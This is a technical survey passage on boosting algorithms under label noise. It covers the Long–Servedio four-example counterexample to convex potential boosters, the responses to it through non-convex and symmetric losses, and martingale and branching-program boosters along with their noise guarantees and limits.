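The cap also helps make a learner differentially private, meaning that replacing one person's record changes the probability of any output only slightly. Suppose the weak learner averages the labeled points, as in Servedio's algorithm for linear rules. Under a cap, one record has at most 1/(κm) of the weight, so replacing it moves the average very little, and a small amount of random noise hides the change. If one record could have half the weight, the noise needed to hide the change would also obscure the average.

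A record can also affect every other record's weight through the scaling factor in each projection, and these effects build up when each round starts from already projected weights. LazyBregBoost, the booster by Bun and colleagues, avoids this buildup by recomputing the unprojected weights from the list of earlier classifiers in each round and then projecting once. Given that list, one person's record does not affect anyone else's unprojected weight.

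For linear rules whose clean points lie at a relative distance of at least μ from the boundary, the method needs order 1/(ρεμ²) examples, up to logarithmic factors, where a smaller ρ means stronger privacy. This sample size matches that of the best earlier private algorithm. The same procedure also tolerates random label flips at a rate of order εμ, which is modest for random flips, and its output is still a single linear rule.

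Abbas and colleagues use projections in QuantumBoost to reduce running time. A quantum computer can estimate the sum of the weights, which gives the scaling factor, in a number of steps that grows as 1/√κ instead of 1/κ. QuantumBoost also projects only once every 1/γ rounds. The number of rounds stays of order log(1/κ)/γ², and the total running time is of order W/(√κ γ⁴), up to logarithmic factors, where W is the weak learner's running time. The part of the classical version's running time that depends on W grows as W/(κγ²), so QuantumBoost's advantage is greatest when κ is small, but a small γ reduces it.

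Skipping projections weakens the protection against corrupted examples. Between two projections, the raw weights can shrink by a factor of almost e (about 2.7), so an example whose raw weight doesn't shrink can exceed the cap by nearly that factor. For a weak learner with a fixed noise limit, the noise rate that the booster is guaranteed to tolerate falls accordingly. The speedup also requires a memory that a quantum computer can read in superposition, which Abbas and colleagues acknowledge is very hard to build.

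## Random label flips: a four-example data set that defeats convex boosters

Random label flips seem like the easiest kind of noise to handle. *Fundamentals for Binary Classification Under Label Noise* (Diochnos, 2026) explains why. If each label is flipped with probability η, a rule with error e on clean data disagrees on average with a fraction η + (1 − 2η)e of the noisy labels. With 10% flips, a perfect rule disagrees with 10% of the labels and random guessing with 50%. Flips therefore don't change the ranking of rules by error, and an algorithm that minimized the number of disagreements would still find the best rule, given enough data.

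Minimizing that number is computationally hard in general, so AdaBoost and many other boosters minimize a convex function of the margins instead. Long and Servedio proved in a 2008 conference paper, and in full in 2010, that this substitution can ruin the result at any flip rate.

### What the theorem covers

A convex potential is a convex function φ of the margin that never increases, has a continuous derivative that is negative at 0, and tends to 0 as the margin grows. A convex potential booster picks voting weights to reduce the sum of φ(margin) over the training examples. AdaBoost uses φ(z) = e^(−z) and LogitBoost uses ln(1 + e^(−z)). MadaBoost, a version of AdaBoost with capped weights, uses e^(−z) for positive margins and 1 − z otherwise.

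For every convex potential and every flip rate η between 0 and 1/2, there are four examples that a weighted vote of two base classifiers classifies correctly with a positive margin. But if a booster using that potential trains on these examples with labels flipped at rate η, its final vote misclassifies two of the four, which is no better than guessing. More data doesn't help, because the theorem's proof already assumes that exactly a fraction η of the copies of each example have the wrong label, as in an infinitely large sample.

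Long and Servedio choose the examples for a given potential and flip rate, so no single data set has to defeat every booster at every rate. They also analyze a standardized booster for each potential. The original algorithms sometimes choose their step sizes differently, so the theorem strongly suggests, but doesn't prove, that each one fails.

### The four examples

Each example has two features, and the base classifiers return them: h₁(x) = x₁ and h₂(x) = x₂. A vote with weights a and b gives the score ax₁ + bx₂. All four labels are positive, and g is a small positive number.

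| Example | Point | Copies | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large-margin point | (1, 0) | 1 | a |
| Penalizers | (g, −g) | 2 | g(a − b) |
| Puller | (g, 5g) | 1 | g(a + 5b) |

The first classifier alone gets all four examples right. With clean labels, a booster can keep raising a until even the small scores ga are well above zero.

Flipped labels prevent this, because a flipped copy of the large-margin point has margin −a, and its loss keeps growing as a grows. The correctly labeled copies can't offset this growth, because their loss can't fall below 0. So a stays moderate, and if g is small enough, ga is close to 0, so the first classifier contributes almost nothing to the other three scores.

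The booster can change those scores only by changing b. Raising b increases the puller's score five times as much as it lowers each penalizer's, and there are only two penalizers, so the booster raises b. Once b exceeds a, both penalizers have negative scores and the vote misclassifies them.

### AdaBoost with 10% of the labels flipped

Take ten copies of each example, nine with the right label and one with the wrong label. AdaBoost's sum over these 40 copies is

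9e^(−a) + e^a + 2[9e^(−g(a−b)) + e^(g(a−b))] + 9e^(−g(a+5b)) + e^(g(a+5b)).

For g = 0.0041, the minimum is near a = 1.11 and b = 25.5. The penalizers then score 0.0041 × (1.11 − 25.5) = −0.10, and the puller scores 0.0041 × (1.11 + 127.5) = 0.53. The table compares this vote with the best one that uses only the first classifier.

| | Score, first classifier only | Part of the sum | Score at the minimum | Part of the sum |
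|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large-margin point | 1.11 | 6.00 | 1.11 | 6.00 |
| Two penalizers | 0.005 | 19.93 | −0.10 | 21.70 |
| Puller | 0.005 | 9.96 | 0.53 | 7.01 |
| Total | | 35.89 | | 34.71 |

Misclassifying the penalizers adds 1.77 to the sum, but scoring the puller higher subtracts 2.95. No vote that classifies all four examples correctly can bring the sum below 35.78, so by AdaBoost's measure the vote that gets half of them wrong is better.

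At the minimum, the one flipped copy of the large-margin point weighs e^1.11, or about 3.0. Its nine clean copies weigh 0.33 each, so together they only just balance it.

At a 10% flip rate, the classifier that minimizes AdaBoost's loss misclassifies the penalizers for every g below about 0.074, not only 0.0041. For larger g, it gets all four examples right.

### Early stopping and limits on the voting weights

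With g = 0.0041, stopping AdaBoost after the first round would work. In that round it picks h₁, gives it a weight of 1.11 and classifies every example correctly. In the second round it gives h₂ a weight of about 25.5, and the combined classifier then makes errors.

Long and Servedio close this loophole by rotating the four points around the origin, which rotates the minimum too, until the minimum lies on the axis of one base classifier. If the booster picks that classifier first, it reaches the minimum in one step and stays there in all later rounds.

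The booster picks the right axis only if g is not too small. For AdaBoost at a 10% flip rate, the proof gives g ≈ 0.07, with the minimum near (1.32, 1.41) before the rotation. The penalizers then score only slightly below zero, at about −0.006, but the booster still misclassifies them in every round.

The theorem also covers boosters that keep the total voting weight, |a| + |b|, below a limit C fixed in advance. For these, Long and Servedio use different data, with one positive example at (2g, −g) and another, with slightly less weight, at (−g, 2g). Equal votes classify both correctly. But if g is tiny compared with 1/C, every score the booster can reach is close to 0, where the potential is almost a straight line, so a gain in margin lowers the potential by almost the same amount whether or not the example is already correct. The booster therefore maximizes the average margin by putting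 all its voting weight on h₁, which misclassifies the second example.

The same calculation with clean labels gives the same wrong vote, because the limit is too tight for the data, so this result has little to do with noise. Long and Servedio leave open whether a limit chosen after seeing the data could help, though they suspect it couldn't.

### An experiment with binary classifiers

The base classifiers in the theorem return graded scores. To see whether the failure depends on this, Long and Servedio built a similar problem from 21 features that are all +1 or −1, with each feature serving as a classifier. They generated 100 data sets of 4,000 examples each, choosing every label at random and then setting the features to fit it:

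- In 1,000 large-margin examples, all 21 features match the label.
- In 1,000 pullers, the first 11 features match and the last 10 don't.
- In 2,000 penalizers, a random five of the first 11 features match, and so do a random six of the last 10.

At least 11 features match in every example, so a plain majority vote of all 21 makes no mistakes. A majority vote of only the first 11 gets every penalizer wrong.

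They then flipped 10% of the labels and ran each booster for 100 rounds. The average training error was 33% for AdaBoost, 30% for LogitBoost and 27% for MadaBoost. The plain majority vote would have had an error of about 10% against the flipped labels and 0% against the true ones. The boosters can therefore fail without graded scores, although their error here is lower than the 50% in the theorem. Long and Servedio did not prove a version of the theorem for binary classifiers.

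### Why MadaBoost fails despite its cap

MadaBoost caps example weights, as SmoothBoost does, and SmoothBoost's guarantee covers even malicious noise. But at a 10% flip rate with g = 0.0041, MadaBoost's potential has its minimum near (2.3, 36), where the penalizers score −0.14.

The two results are compatible because the guarantee covers only low noise rates. For linear rules, Servedio's condition is η ≤ εμ/32, where μ is the relative distance from the boundary. On the four examples, μ equals g, and getting all of them right requires a target error ε below 1/4. With g = 0.0041, the condition allows a noise rate of at most about 0.003%. The theorem fixes the flip rate first and then makes g small enough, so its data always fall outside the guarantee.

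The flipped examples have 10% of the weight before the booster reweights anything, but the guarantee for Servedio's averaging weak learner only covers corruption of up to μ/4 of the weight, or about 0.1% here.

Limiting the weights still makes a large difference on this data. For g = 0.0041, the table shows roughly the highest flip rate at which the minimum of each potential classifies all four examples correctly.

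| Potential | Highest harmless flip rate |
|---|---|
| AdaBoost | 10⁻¹⁸ |
| LogitBoost | 0.5% |
| MadaBoost | 1% |

In AdaBoost, the weight of a flipped large-margin example grows exponentially with a, so even an extremely low flip rate eventually stops a from rising. MadaBoost and LogitBoost limit that weight. For small g, they tolerate flip rates up to about 2.4g and 1.2g respectively, so their noise tolerance on this data shrinks in proportion to the margin. MadaBoost's threshold is about 300 times the rate that Servedio's condition allows, but both are proportional to the margin.

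The theorem rules out a convex potential booster that tolerates some fixed flip rate however small the margin is. Boosters that build branching programs do have this tolerance, and Long and Servedio note that one of them learns the four examples perfectly.

A later experiment also points to the importance of the margin. Cheamanunkul, Ettinger and Freund (2014), in *Non-Convex Boosting Overcomes Random Label Noise*, used the 21-feature problem with 10% flips and measured error against the true labels of new examples. AdaBoost's error was 23% on the original version, in which 11 features matched in each puller and penalizer, and 2% when 13 matched.

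### Is the linear vote to blame?

Mansour, Nock and Williamson (2022) argue in *What killed the Convex Booster?* that researchers have drawn the wrong lesson from the theorem. They collected dozens of papers that cite it and found that almost all take it to show a defect of convex losses or of boosting, usually without mentioning that the classifier is a linear vote. They published the final version in 2023 as *Random Classification Noise does not defeat All Convex Potential Boosters Irrespective of Model Choice*.

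Their evidence is ModaBoost, a convex booster. In each round it selects a region of the data, trains a weak classifier on the examples there, and updates only that region's scores. If the region is always the whole space, the result is a linear vote. Other choices of region produce decision trees, nearest-neighbor classifiers or branching programs.

On the four examples, ModaBoost with linear votes drops to 50% accuracy, and with the squared loss this takes at most two rounds. With trees or nearest neighbors, it makes the best possible predictions at every flip rate Mansour and colleagues tried. They also show that linear votes fail with losses that treat the two labels differently. With enough noise, such a loss can make the booster misclassify three of the four examples.

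This data is easy for a tree because all four labels are positive, so the tree can predict "positive" everywhere without splitting. A linear vote could do the same if it had a third base classifier that always returned 1.

A fairer test adds a mirror image of each example, reflected through the origin and labeled negative. A constant classifier then does no better than chance, and AdaBoost's linear vote fails exactly as before. A tree still succeeds, though it now needs one split, at x₁ = 0, so the argument for richer models still holds.

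This is because if a fraction p of the examples in a leaf are truly positive, the expected fraction with positive labels is η + (1 − 2η)p, which lies on the same side of 1/2 as p. Mansour and colleagues prove that symmetric losses then give every leaf the right sign, assuming the booster sees the whole domain and the flip rate η is known.

With limited data, some leaves will have the wrong majority label by chance. At a 20% flip rate, this happens in about 6% of leaves with five examples and in 20% of leaves with one. Dietterich boosted full decision trees, which are far richer than linear votes, and AdaBoost still did worse than bagging when 5% of the labels were wrong. A richer model avoids the failure on the four-example data set, but it can still fit individual wrong labels.

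Van Rooyen, Menon and Williamson (2015) had already described this trade-off in *Learning with Symmetric Label Noise*. If a learning algorithm can use any function, random flips do not change the accuracy of the best classifier under any standard convex loss, but learning such a flexible function takes more data. Long and Servedio (2010) made the related point that a booster with an unrestricted function can give every point the same modest score, so that no flipped copy has an especially large loss. In the AdaBoost example, that score would be 1.10.

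The failure requires both a linear vote and a convex potential. The 2023 abstract's claim that losses and algorithms are not to blame is too strong, because some boosters with non-convex losses avoid the failure even though they use linear votes.

### Boosters that give up on some examples

Yoav Freund's boosters reduce the weight of examples that are misclassified by a very large margin. The idea comes from boost-by-majority, which fixes the number of rounds in advance and gives every classifier an equal vote. Its potential is the probability that an example will end up misclassified if each remaining classifier is right with probability 1/2 + γ. The example's weight depends on how much the next vote changes that probability. An example that is ten votes behind with five rounds left can't recover, so its weight is zero.

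BrownBoost takes this idea to the limit of infinitely many tiny steps, which lets it give larger votes to more accurate classifiers. Its potential changes during training and ends as a step function that counts mistakes. RobustBoost, from *A more robust boosting algorithm* (2009), uses a slightly different limit.

AdaBoost.α, a booster from *Smoothly Giving up* (2023), has a parameter α that controls how it weights examples. It uses AdaBoost's weights at α = 1/2, logistic weights at α = 1, and weights from non-convex losses at α > 1. Compared with an example with a margin of 0, one with a margin of −5 gets 148 times the weight at α = 1/2, twice the weight at α = 1, and only 1/38 of the weight as α goes to infinity.

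Cheamanunkul and colleagues tested Freund's boosters on the 21-feature problem with 1,600 training examples and 200 rounds. The table gives the average error over ten runs, measured on new examples with true labels. The LogitBoost column gives results from their own implementation.

| Labels flipped | AdaBoost | LogitBoost | BrownBoost | RobustBoost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 23% | 22% | 0% | 1% |
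| 20% | 23% | 23% | 3% | 5% |
| 30% | 24% | 24% | 9% | 12% |

These boosters need a target error rate, which is a guess at how many examples to give up on. When Cheamanunkul and colleagues set it two percentage points above the true flip rate, the training error against the true labels was zero in five of six cases. When they set it two points below, the error was between 28% and 40%, higher than AdaBoost's in the table. The results in the table come from a tuning procedure that starts with a target of zero and raises it whenever training gets stuck.

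Other non-convex boosters have also done well on this problem. ARB-2, from *Boosting in the presence of outliers* (2015), had lower error than AdaBoost, LogitBoost and RobustBoost. But Long and Servedio designed the problem to make convex boosters fail, so success on it is weak evidence of how a booster will do on ordinary data. In Mazuelas and Álvarez's comparison with clean labels, RobustBoost's error was 0.6 to 2 percentage points higher than AdaBoost's on all eight real data sets.

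A non-convex loss does not guarantee robustness to random label flips. It can have several local minima, and training may stop at a poor one. Van Rooyen and colleagues present evidence that random flips can change the accuracy of linear rules trained with some of the non-convex losses proposed by others as remedies.

### Losses that cancel out the flips

Van Rooyen and colleagues proposed a convex loss that avoids the theorem, the unhinged loss φ(z) = 1 − z. For any margin z, φ(z) + φ(−z) = 2, so the expected loss with flipped labels is

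(1 − η)φ(z) + ηφ(−z) = (1 − 2η)φ(z) + 2η.

The flips only rescale the loss and add a constant, so they don't change which vote minimizes it. Apart from scaling and shifting, this is the only convex loss for which the losses on an example's two possible labels always add up to a constant. It is not a convex potential because it decreases without bound as the margin grows. The nine clean copies of the large-margin point can therefore always outweigh the flipped one.

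If the voting weights have bounded length, the minimizer points in the direction of the average of the labeled examples, as Servedio's averaging weak learner does. For the four examples, that direction is (1 + 3g, 3g). The penalizers' score is proportional to g(1 + 3g) − 3g² = g, which is positive, so the vote classifies all four examples correctly at any flip rate below 1/2.

Long and Servedio's *The perils of being unhinged* gives a similar data set as a counterexample, with the puller much farther out. All labels are again positive. A quarter of the weight is at (1, 0), a quarter at (g, √(1 − g²)), and half at (g, −2g). The first feature alone classifies everything correctly. For g = 0.05, the average example is about (0.29, 0.20), so the points at (g, −2g) score about −0.006 and the vote misclassifies them even without label flips.

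The squared loss (1 − z)² isn't a convex potential, because it rises again for margins above 1, but it also fails on the original four examples. With g = 0.0041 and clean labels, the voting weights that minimize it are about (1.01, 27.0), which misclassify both penalizers. Random flips only scale these weights down, so the errors remain.

Long and Servedio acknowledge that the unhinged loss has given reasonable results on natural data. Neural network research also still uses losses that cancel out random flips, for example in *Symmetrization of Loss Functions for Robust Training of Neural Networks* (2026). The basic guarantee applies in the limit of infinite data.

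In 2025, Mazuelas and Álvarez proved bounds for boosting that also cover finite samples and uneven flip rates. Their booster, RMBoost, maximizes the average margin minus a penalty on the total voting weight, and keeps every score between −1/2 and 1/2. When every label has the same chance of being flipped, the extra error from the flips disappears as the sample grows. As with the unhinged loss, however, this guarantee compares RMBoost's error only with the error it has on clean data. A separate bound compares it with the best possible classifier, but is useful only if some vote of the base classifiers comes close to that classifier.

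The four examples show why that condition matters. RMBoost's default penalty is 1/√m per unit of voting weight, and its training algorithm enforces the score limits only on the training points. With g = 0.0041, 10% flips and the two features as base classifiers, the average margin of h₂ is 0.6g, or about 0.0025. Below about 165,000 training examples, the penalty exceeds this margin, so RMBoost gives h₂ no weight and classifies all four points correctly. Above that number, the penalty is smaller than the margin, the weights become about (0.5, 24), and RMBoost misclassifies both penalizers. With clean labels, the same change happens at about 106,000 examples.

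## Martingale boosting: sorting examples by predictions instead of reweighting by mistakes

In AdaBoost, SmoothBoost and related algorithms, a wrong label distorts the example's weight in every round. Martingale boosting removes most of this dependence on labels. It sorts examples into bins by what earlier classifiers predicted, whether or not the predictions were correct, and trains a separate classifier on each bin. Long and Servedio presented it at a conference in 2005, three years before their theorem about the four-example data set. *Martingale Boosting* (Long and Servedio, 2008) gives the full proofs.

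### Bins and paths

Training runs through stages t = 0, 1, …, T − 1. Stage t has t + 1 bins, numbered 0 to t, and an example is in bin i if i of the t classifiers it has passed through predicted +. The booster runs the weak learner once on each bin. An example's bin number goes up by one for the next stage if its bin's classifier predicts +, and stays the same if it predicts −. The final classifier outputs + if an example's final bin number is at least T/2, and − otherwise.

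The table follows one example through four stages.

| Stage | Bins in this stage | The example's bin | Prediction of that bin's classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | + |
| 1 | 0, 1 | 1 | − |
| 2 | 0, 1, 2 | 1 | + |
| 3 | 0, 1, 2, 3 | 2 | + |

The example ends in bin 3, which is above the middle bin (2), so the final classifier outputs +. The booster trained ten classifiers in these four stages, and four of them classified the example.

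An example with the predictions −, + in its first two stages would also reach bin 1. Because different paths meet again, each stage has only one more bin than the last, whereas a decision tree could double its leaves every time. The result is a branching program, a layered graph that routes each example from node to node.

Boost-by-majority uses the same grid of positions but trains a single classifier per stage for all of them. Long and Servedio could not prove comparable noise tolerance for it, and they suspect that martingale boosting's separate classifiers for each position play an important role.

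### A biased random walk

Assume for now that every classifier has an advantage on each label separately, meaning that it correctly classifies at least a fraction 1/2 + γ of the positive examples in its bin and at least the same fraction of the negative ones. A random positive example then moves up with probability at least 1/2 + γ in every stage, and a random negative example moves up with probability at most 1/2 − γ. After enough stages, nearly all positives are above the middle and nearly all negatives are below it.

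The classifiers' mistakes don't have to be independent. Suppose the classifier in stage 0 misses 40% of the positives because they are hard to recognize. Those examples go to bin 0 of the next stage, where they are the only positives, so the classifier for that bin has to get at least 60% of them right.

For the proof, let Xₜ be the bin number of a random positive example at stage t, and let γₜ be the smallest advantage in any bin of that stage. Whatever bin the example is in, its expected next bin number is at least Xₜ + 1/2 + γₜ. Now subtract the guaranteed progress:

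Yₜ = Xₜ − Σ (1/2 + γₛ), summed over the stages s before t.

The expected value of Yₜ₊₁, given Yₜ, is at least Yₜ. A sequence with this property is a submartingale, which explains the algorithm's name. Azuma's inequality limits how far a submartingale can fall through bad luck. If it starts at 0 and never changes by more than 1 in a step, then after T steps

Pr[Y_T ≤ −λ] ≤ exp(−λ²/(2T)).

The final classifier can get the positive example wrong only if X_T is at most T/2, which is the same as Y_T ≤ −Σγₜ. Setting λ = Σγₜ and repeating the argument for negative examples gives

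error ≤ exp(−(Σγₜ)²/(2T)).

With γ = 0.1 in every stage, the bound reaches 1% after about 921 stages, compared with 231 rounds for AdaBoost. Much of the difference arises because the bound allows Yₜ to change by up to 1 per step, although it changes by at most 0.6 here. Using 0.6 in Azuma's inequality lowers the count to 332 stages. If every classifier gets exactly 60% of each label right, X_T has the same distribution as the number of heads in T tosses of a coin with a 60% chance of heads, and about 130 stages are enough.

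The number of classifiers is a bigger problem. T stages need T(T + 1)/2 of them, or about 425,000 for 921 stages. The booster has to train them all, although classifying a new point takes only 921 evaluations.

### Balancing an ordinary weak learner

An ordinary weak learner guarantees only that its total error is at most 1/2 − γ. In a bin with 80% positives, it can achieve an error of 20% by always predicting +, which does not help separate positives from negatives. The booster therefore reweights each bin so that positives and negatives each have half the weight, and a constant prediction has an error of exactly 1/2.

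Reweighting alone is not enough, because with γ = 0.1 the weak learner may still return a classifier that gets every positive right but only 20% of the negatives. Its balanced error is 40%, but it sends most negatives the wrong way. It predicts + for 90% of the weight, so the booster keeps each + with probability 0.5/0.9, or 56%, and changes the others to −. Each prediction now covers half the weight, and the classifier is right on 56% of the positives and 56% of the negatives.

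In general, this step preserves at least half of the advantage on each side. Replacing γₜ with γₜ/2 in the error bound gives exp(−(Σγₜ)²/(8T)). The example with γ = 0.1 and 1% error now takes about 3,684 stages and 6.8 million classifiers. Long and Servedio note that decision stumps, which compare one feature with a threshold, can often avoid this loss of advantage, because shifting the threshold evens out the two kinds of error and raises the total error only modestly.

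Balancing is also slow in a bin where nearly all examples have the same label, because the booster has to wait for the rare ones. The booster freezes such a bin if its rare examples make up less than a fraction ε/(T(T + 1)) of all the data. It then trains no classifier there and gives the common label to every example that arrives. There are at most T(T + 1)/2 bins, so freezing adds at most ε/2 to the error.

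### Why random flips do little harm

Flipping an example's label does not change its path, because each prediction depends only on the point. The mislabeled examples therefore spread over the bins in the same proportions as the others, so about a fraction η of the labels in every bin are wrong, as in the original data. The theorem assumes fresh examples for each bin. If the booster reuses one sample, earlier classifiers may have fitted some of the wrong labels, making the paths depend slightly on those labels.

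Labels matter when the booster rebalances a bin. Suppose 20% of the examples in a bin are truly positive and the noise rate η is 10%. If the booster gave the + and − labels equal total weight, 24% of the true negatives, by weight, would have the wrong label, but only 4% of the true positives would. The weak learner's guarantee holds only when true positives and true negatives are equally likely to be mislabeled.

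Kalai and Servedio (2005), in *Boosting in the presence of noise*, had already solved this problem for another booster. Let ρ be the true share of the rarer label, here +. Their filter does two things:

- It rejects each example labeled − with probability (1 − 2ρ)/(1 − ρ − η), which is 6/7 here.
- It changes each + label to − with probability (1 − 2ρ)η(1 − η)/((1 − ρ − η)(ρ + η − 2ρη)), which is about 30% here.

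The table shows the effect on 1,000 examples.

| | True +, labeled + | True +, labeled − | True −, labeled + | True −, labeled − |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arriving in the bin | 180 | 20 | 80 | 720 |
| After rejection | 180 | 3 | 80 | 103 |
| After relabeling | 127 | 56 | 56 | 127 |

Rejection leaves 183 truly positive and 183 truly negative examples, but 2% of the positives and 44% of the negatives have the wrong label. Relabeling brings both error rates to 31%, so the weak learner again gets ordinary random label flips, but at a higher rate than before. To apply the filter, the booster has to know η or try several values. It can then work out ρ from the observed share of + labels.

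As ρ falls toward η, the flip rate after filtering approaches 1/2, and the bin becomes useless for training. The noise-tolerant version of martingale boosting therefore freezes a bin once the true share of its rarer label is below η + τ/3, where τ is a small extra error the user accepts. It also freezes any bin that receives less than a fraction 2τ/(3T(T + 1)) of the data.

The rarely reached bins add at most τ/3 to the error, and the other frozen bins add at most η + τ/3. With T = 8 ln(3/τ)/γ² stages, examples that never reach a frozen bin add at most τ/3. The final error on true labels is therefore at most η + τ. For γ = 0.1 and τ = 0.01, T is about 4,560.

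The data's margin does not appear in this guarantee, but the weak learner has to tolerate random label flips at any rate below 1/2. On the four-example data set, where every true label is positive, the booster freezes its only bin in stage 0 and makes no mistakes.

### The barrier at the noise rate

Kalai and Servedio proved that if one-way functions exist, no efficient black-box booster can get its error below the noise rate η by any fixed amount. An error of η + τ is therefore essentially the best such a booster can achieve, even though many other algorithms can learn to any accuracy despite random flips. A one-way function is easy to compute but hard to invert, and most of cryptography depends on such functions. A black-box booster runs the weak learner and uses its classifiers without inspecting its code. All known boosters work this way.

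The obstacle is again balancing. Suppose 8% of the points are truly positive and η is 10%. The classifier that always answers − has an error of 8%, and to improve on it, the booster has to give the weak learner a more balanced set. Even the natural choice of keeping only examples labeled + may not be enough. Positive points with a correct label are 7.2% of the data and negative points with a flipped label are 9.2%, so only 44% of the examples labeled + are truly positive. Always answering − still has an advantage of 0.06 on these examples, so the weak learner may return that classifier again.

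To turn this into a proof, Kalai and Servedio construct a weak learner that reveals as little as possible. It has the target rule built in but returns it only when its sample contains many different points and nearly half of them are positive. If a booster tries to get around this by repeating one positive and one negative example many times, the weak learner returns a lookup table for the repeated points and − for everything else, which the booster could have built itself. The booster can't learn the target rule on its own either, because the rule is pseudorandom, meaning that no efficient algorithm can tell it from random labels.

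Some limit on computing time is necessary, because with unlimited time a booster could try every guess about which labels are wrong and run an ordinary booster on each corrected sample.

Kalai and Servedio also found a condition that removes the barrier. They define an "okay learner" as one that receives the noisy, unbalanced data and still returns a classifier with an advantage on the balanced version of that data. The classifier's predictions must therefore be positively correlated with the true labels, which an ordinary weak learner doesn't guarantee. Suppose the true rule is "all three switches are on" and a classifier tests whether all three are off. The two rules disagree on only two of the eight settings, so the classifier has a large advantage, although its correlation with the true rule is negative. With an okay learner, the booster never needs to rebalance noisy examples, and it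 can reach any target error.

### Kalai and Servedio's booster

Their own booster also reaches an error of η + τ. It modifies an algorithm by Yishay Mansour and David McAllester that grows a branching program one leaf at a time. If a fraction p of the examples in a leaf are positive, the leaf's uncertainty is 2√(p(1 − p)), which is 1 for an even mix and 0 for a pure leaf. The total uncertainty weights each leaf by the share of the data that reaches it. The total is always at least twice the error of predicting the majority label in every leaf. On clean data the algorithm repeats two steps:

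1. Run the weak learner on a balanced version of each leaf, and make the one split that lowers the total uncertainty most.
2. Merge pairs of leaves with similar values of p, as long as all the merges together undo less than half of the last split's gain.

A split with advantage γ multiplies the leaf's uncertainty by at most √(1 − 4γ²), the same factor as in AdaBoost's error bound. But a split improves only one leaf, while AdaBoost gets this factor for the whole sample in every round. Without merging, the number of leaves could grow exponentially in 1/γ². Merging keeps it at order 1/γ², up to logarithms, and the booster needs order 1/γ⁴ splits. For γ = 0.1 and 1% error on clean data, the bound is about 28 million splits, each with its own classifier.

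To handle random flips, the booster uses the filter described above and stops working on any leaf where the true share of the rarer label falls below η + τ/2. Martingale boosting takes both ideas from this booster and improves on it with a simpler proof, a smaller bound and a layout known before training starts.

### Longer steps for better classifiers

Martingale boosting gives every prediction the same one-bin step, so it makes poor use of an unusually good classifier. Suppose every tenth stage has an advantage of 0.3 and all the others have 0.01. With an ordinary weak learner, the bound exp(−(Σγₜ)²/(8T)) falls to 1% after about 24,200 stages. AdaBoost's bound depends on the sum of the squared advantages and falls to 1% after about 250 rounds.

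*Adaptive Martingale Boosting* (Long and Servedio, 2008) closed much of this gap by setting the step size from the advantage. Each example starts at 0 on a line, and the sign of its final position determines the output. In stage t, the example moves right by γₜ if the weak learner predicts + and left by γₜ if it predicts −. If the weak learner instead returns a score h(x) between −1 and +1, the example moves by γₜh(x).

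With different step sizes, paths that used to meet in the same bin end at slightly different positions, and the number of positions could double in every stage. To prevent this, the algorithm allows only multiples of γₜ/2 and randomly rounds other positions up or down. If γₜ is 0.2 and an example should move to 0.13, it goes to 0.1 with probability 70% and to 0.2 with probability 30%, so its average position is still 0.13.

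After balancing, the average of label times prediction is at least γₜ for each label. A positive example therefore moves right by at least γₜ · γₜ on average, and after subtracting this progress no step exceeds 2γₜ, even with rounding. Azuma's inequality for steps of different sizes then gives

error ≤ exp(−(Σγₜ²)²/(2Σ(2γₜ)²)) = exp(−Σγₜ²/8).

In the example, reaching 1% error now takes about 4,050 stages. The bound is never worse than before, and it is the same if all the advantages are equal.

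The adaptive version also trains fewer classifiers. The original needs about 1/γ² stages with up to 1/γ² bins each, so the total is of order 1/γ⁴. But a random walk of that length seldom gets more than about 1/γ steps from its starting point, so the bins farther out are nearly empty. The adaptive algorithm freezes examples that pass a cutoff distance from the start and gives them the label of the side they are on. For γ = 0.1 and ε = 0.01, the cutoff in stage 3,684 is about 810 steps. Freezing examples reduces the total to order 1/γ³, up to logarithms, and adds at most ε/2 to the error.

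An example's path still does not depend on its label, so this version also tolerates randomly flipped labels. Neither paper includes experiments, so it is unclear how well either version works on real data.

### Labels and points chosen by an adversary

The theorems for martingale boosting and for Kalai and Servedio's booster cover random label flips but not malicious noise. Long and Servedio chose this deliberately, arguing that an analysis of malicious noise must focus on the worst case and that independent label errors are closer to practical problems.

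The guarantees fail even if the adversary can only make some labels more likely to flip than others. In *Boosting in the Presence of Massart Noise*, Diakonikolas, Kane and colleagues (2021) study labels whose chance of flipping varies from point to point, up to a maximum of η. They explain that Kalai and Servedio's booster fails in its current form because it relies on every label having the same chance of being wrong. Agreement with the observed labels rises and falls with agreement with the true ones only under that condition.

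Diakonikolas and colleagues built a smooth booster for this noise instead. It withholds an example from the weak learner whenever the combined score at that point is strongly positive or strongly negative, because correctly labeled copies of the point might otherwise get less weight than mislabeled ones. The booster's error against the noisy labels comes close to η. They also extended the barrier by showing that, under the same cryptographic assumption, no efficient black-box booster can do much better than η, even if only a small fraction of the labels are wrong.

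A branching program can handle arbitrary labels if the weak learner meets a stronger guarantee. Kalai, Mansour and Verbin (2008), in *On Agnostic Boosting and Parity Learning*, assume that the weak learner beats guessing whenever some rule in the class fits the labels slightly better than chance. Their booster then gets close to the error of the best rule in the class.

Malicious noise also lets an adversary plant points, and the proof for martingale boosting does not hold in that case. An adversary that knows the classifiers trained so far can work out the path of any point, so it can choose points that all go to the same bin. If a fraction η of the sample is corrupted and the bin receives a fraction P of the sample, corrupted examples can make up a fraction η/P of the bin. Stage 99 has 100 bins, which receive 1% of the sample each on average. With 0.1% of the sample corrupted, corrupted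 examples can make up 10% of a bin of average size, and all of a bin that receives only 0.1% of the sample.

Rebalancing can make this worse. Suppose the bin with 1% of the sample consists of clean negatives (0.8% of the sample), clean positives (0.1%), and corrupted examples labeled + (0.1%). When the booster gives both labels equal weight, the corrupted examples' share of the bin's weight rises from 10% to 25%.

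A smooth booster limits the corrupted share of the weight to η/κ. Within a bin, P replaces κ, because each example there counts 1/P times as much as in the whole sample. Martingale boosting sets no useful lower limit on P. On clean data with T = 3,684 and ε = 0.01, it freezes a bin only when the bin's examples with the rarer label make up less than about one in 1.4 billion of all examples.

The damage from one such bin is small, because few clean examples pass through it. But each clean example passes through thousands of bins, and the adversary can attack different ones in different stages. The calculation shows only that the existing guarantee no longer applies, not that an attack would succeed on a given data set. In their comparison of malicious and nasty noise, Blanc and colleagues name smooth boosting as the general way to boost a weak learner that tolerates malicious noise, and they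 do not say that branching programs can do this.

A stronger theorem covers ordinary decision trees, which split leaves but never merge them. In *Popular decision tree algorithms are provably noise tolerant*, Blanc, Lange and colleagues (2022) prove that standard programs such as C4.5 and CART tolerate nasty noise at a rate of order εγ, even though the adversary can concentrate corrupted examples in a few leaves. They average the corruption over the leaves, weighting each leaf in proportion to the clean data that reaches it, and show that this average is at most 2η.

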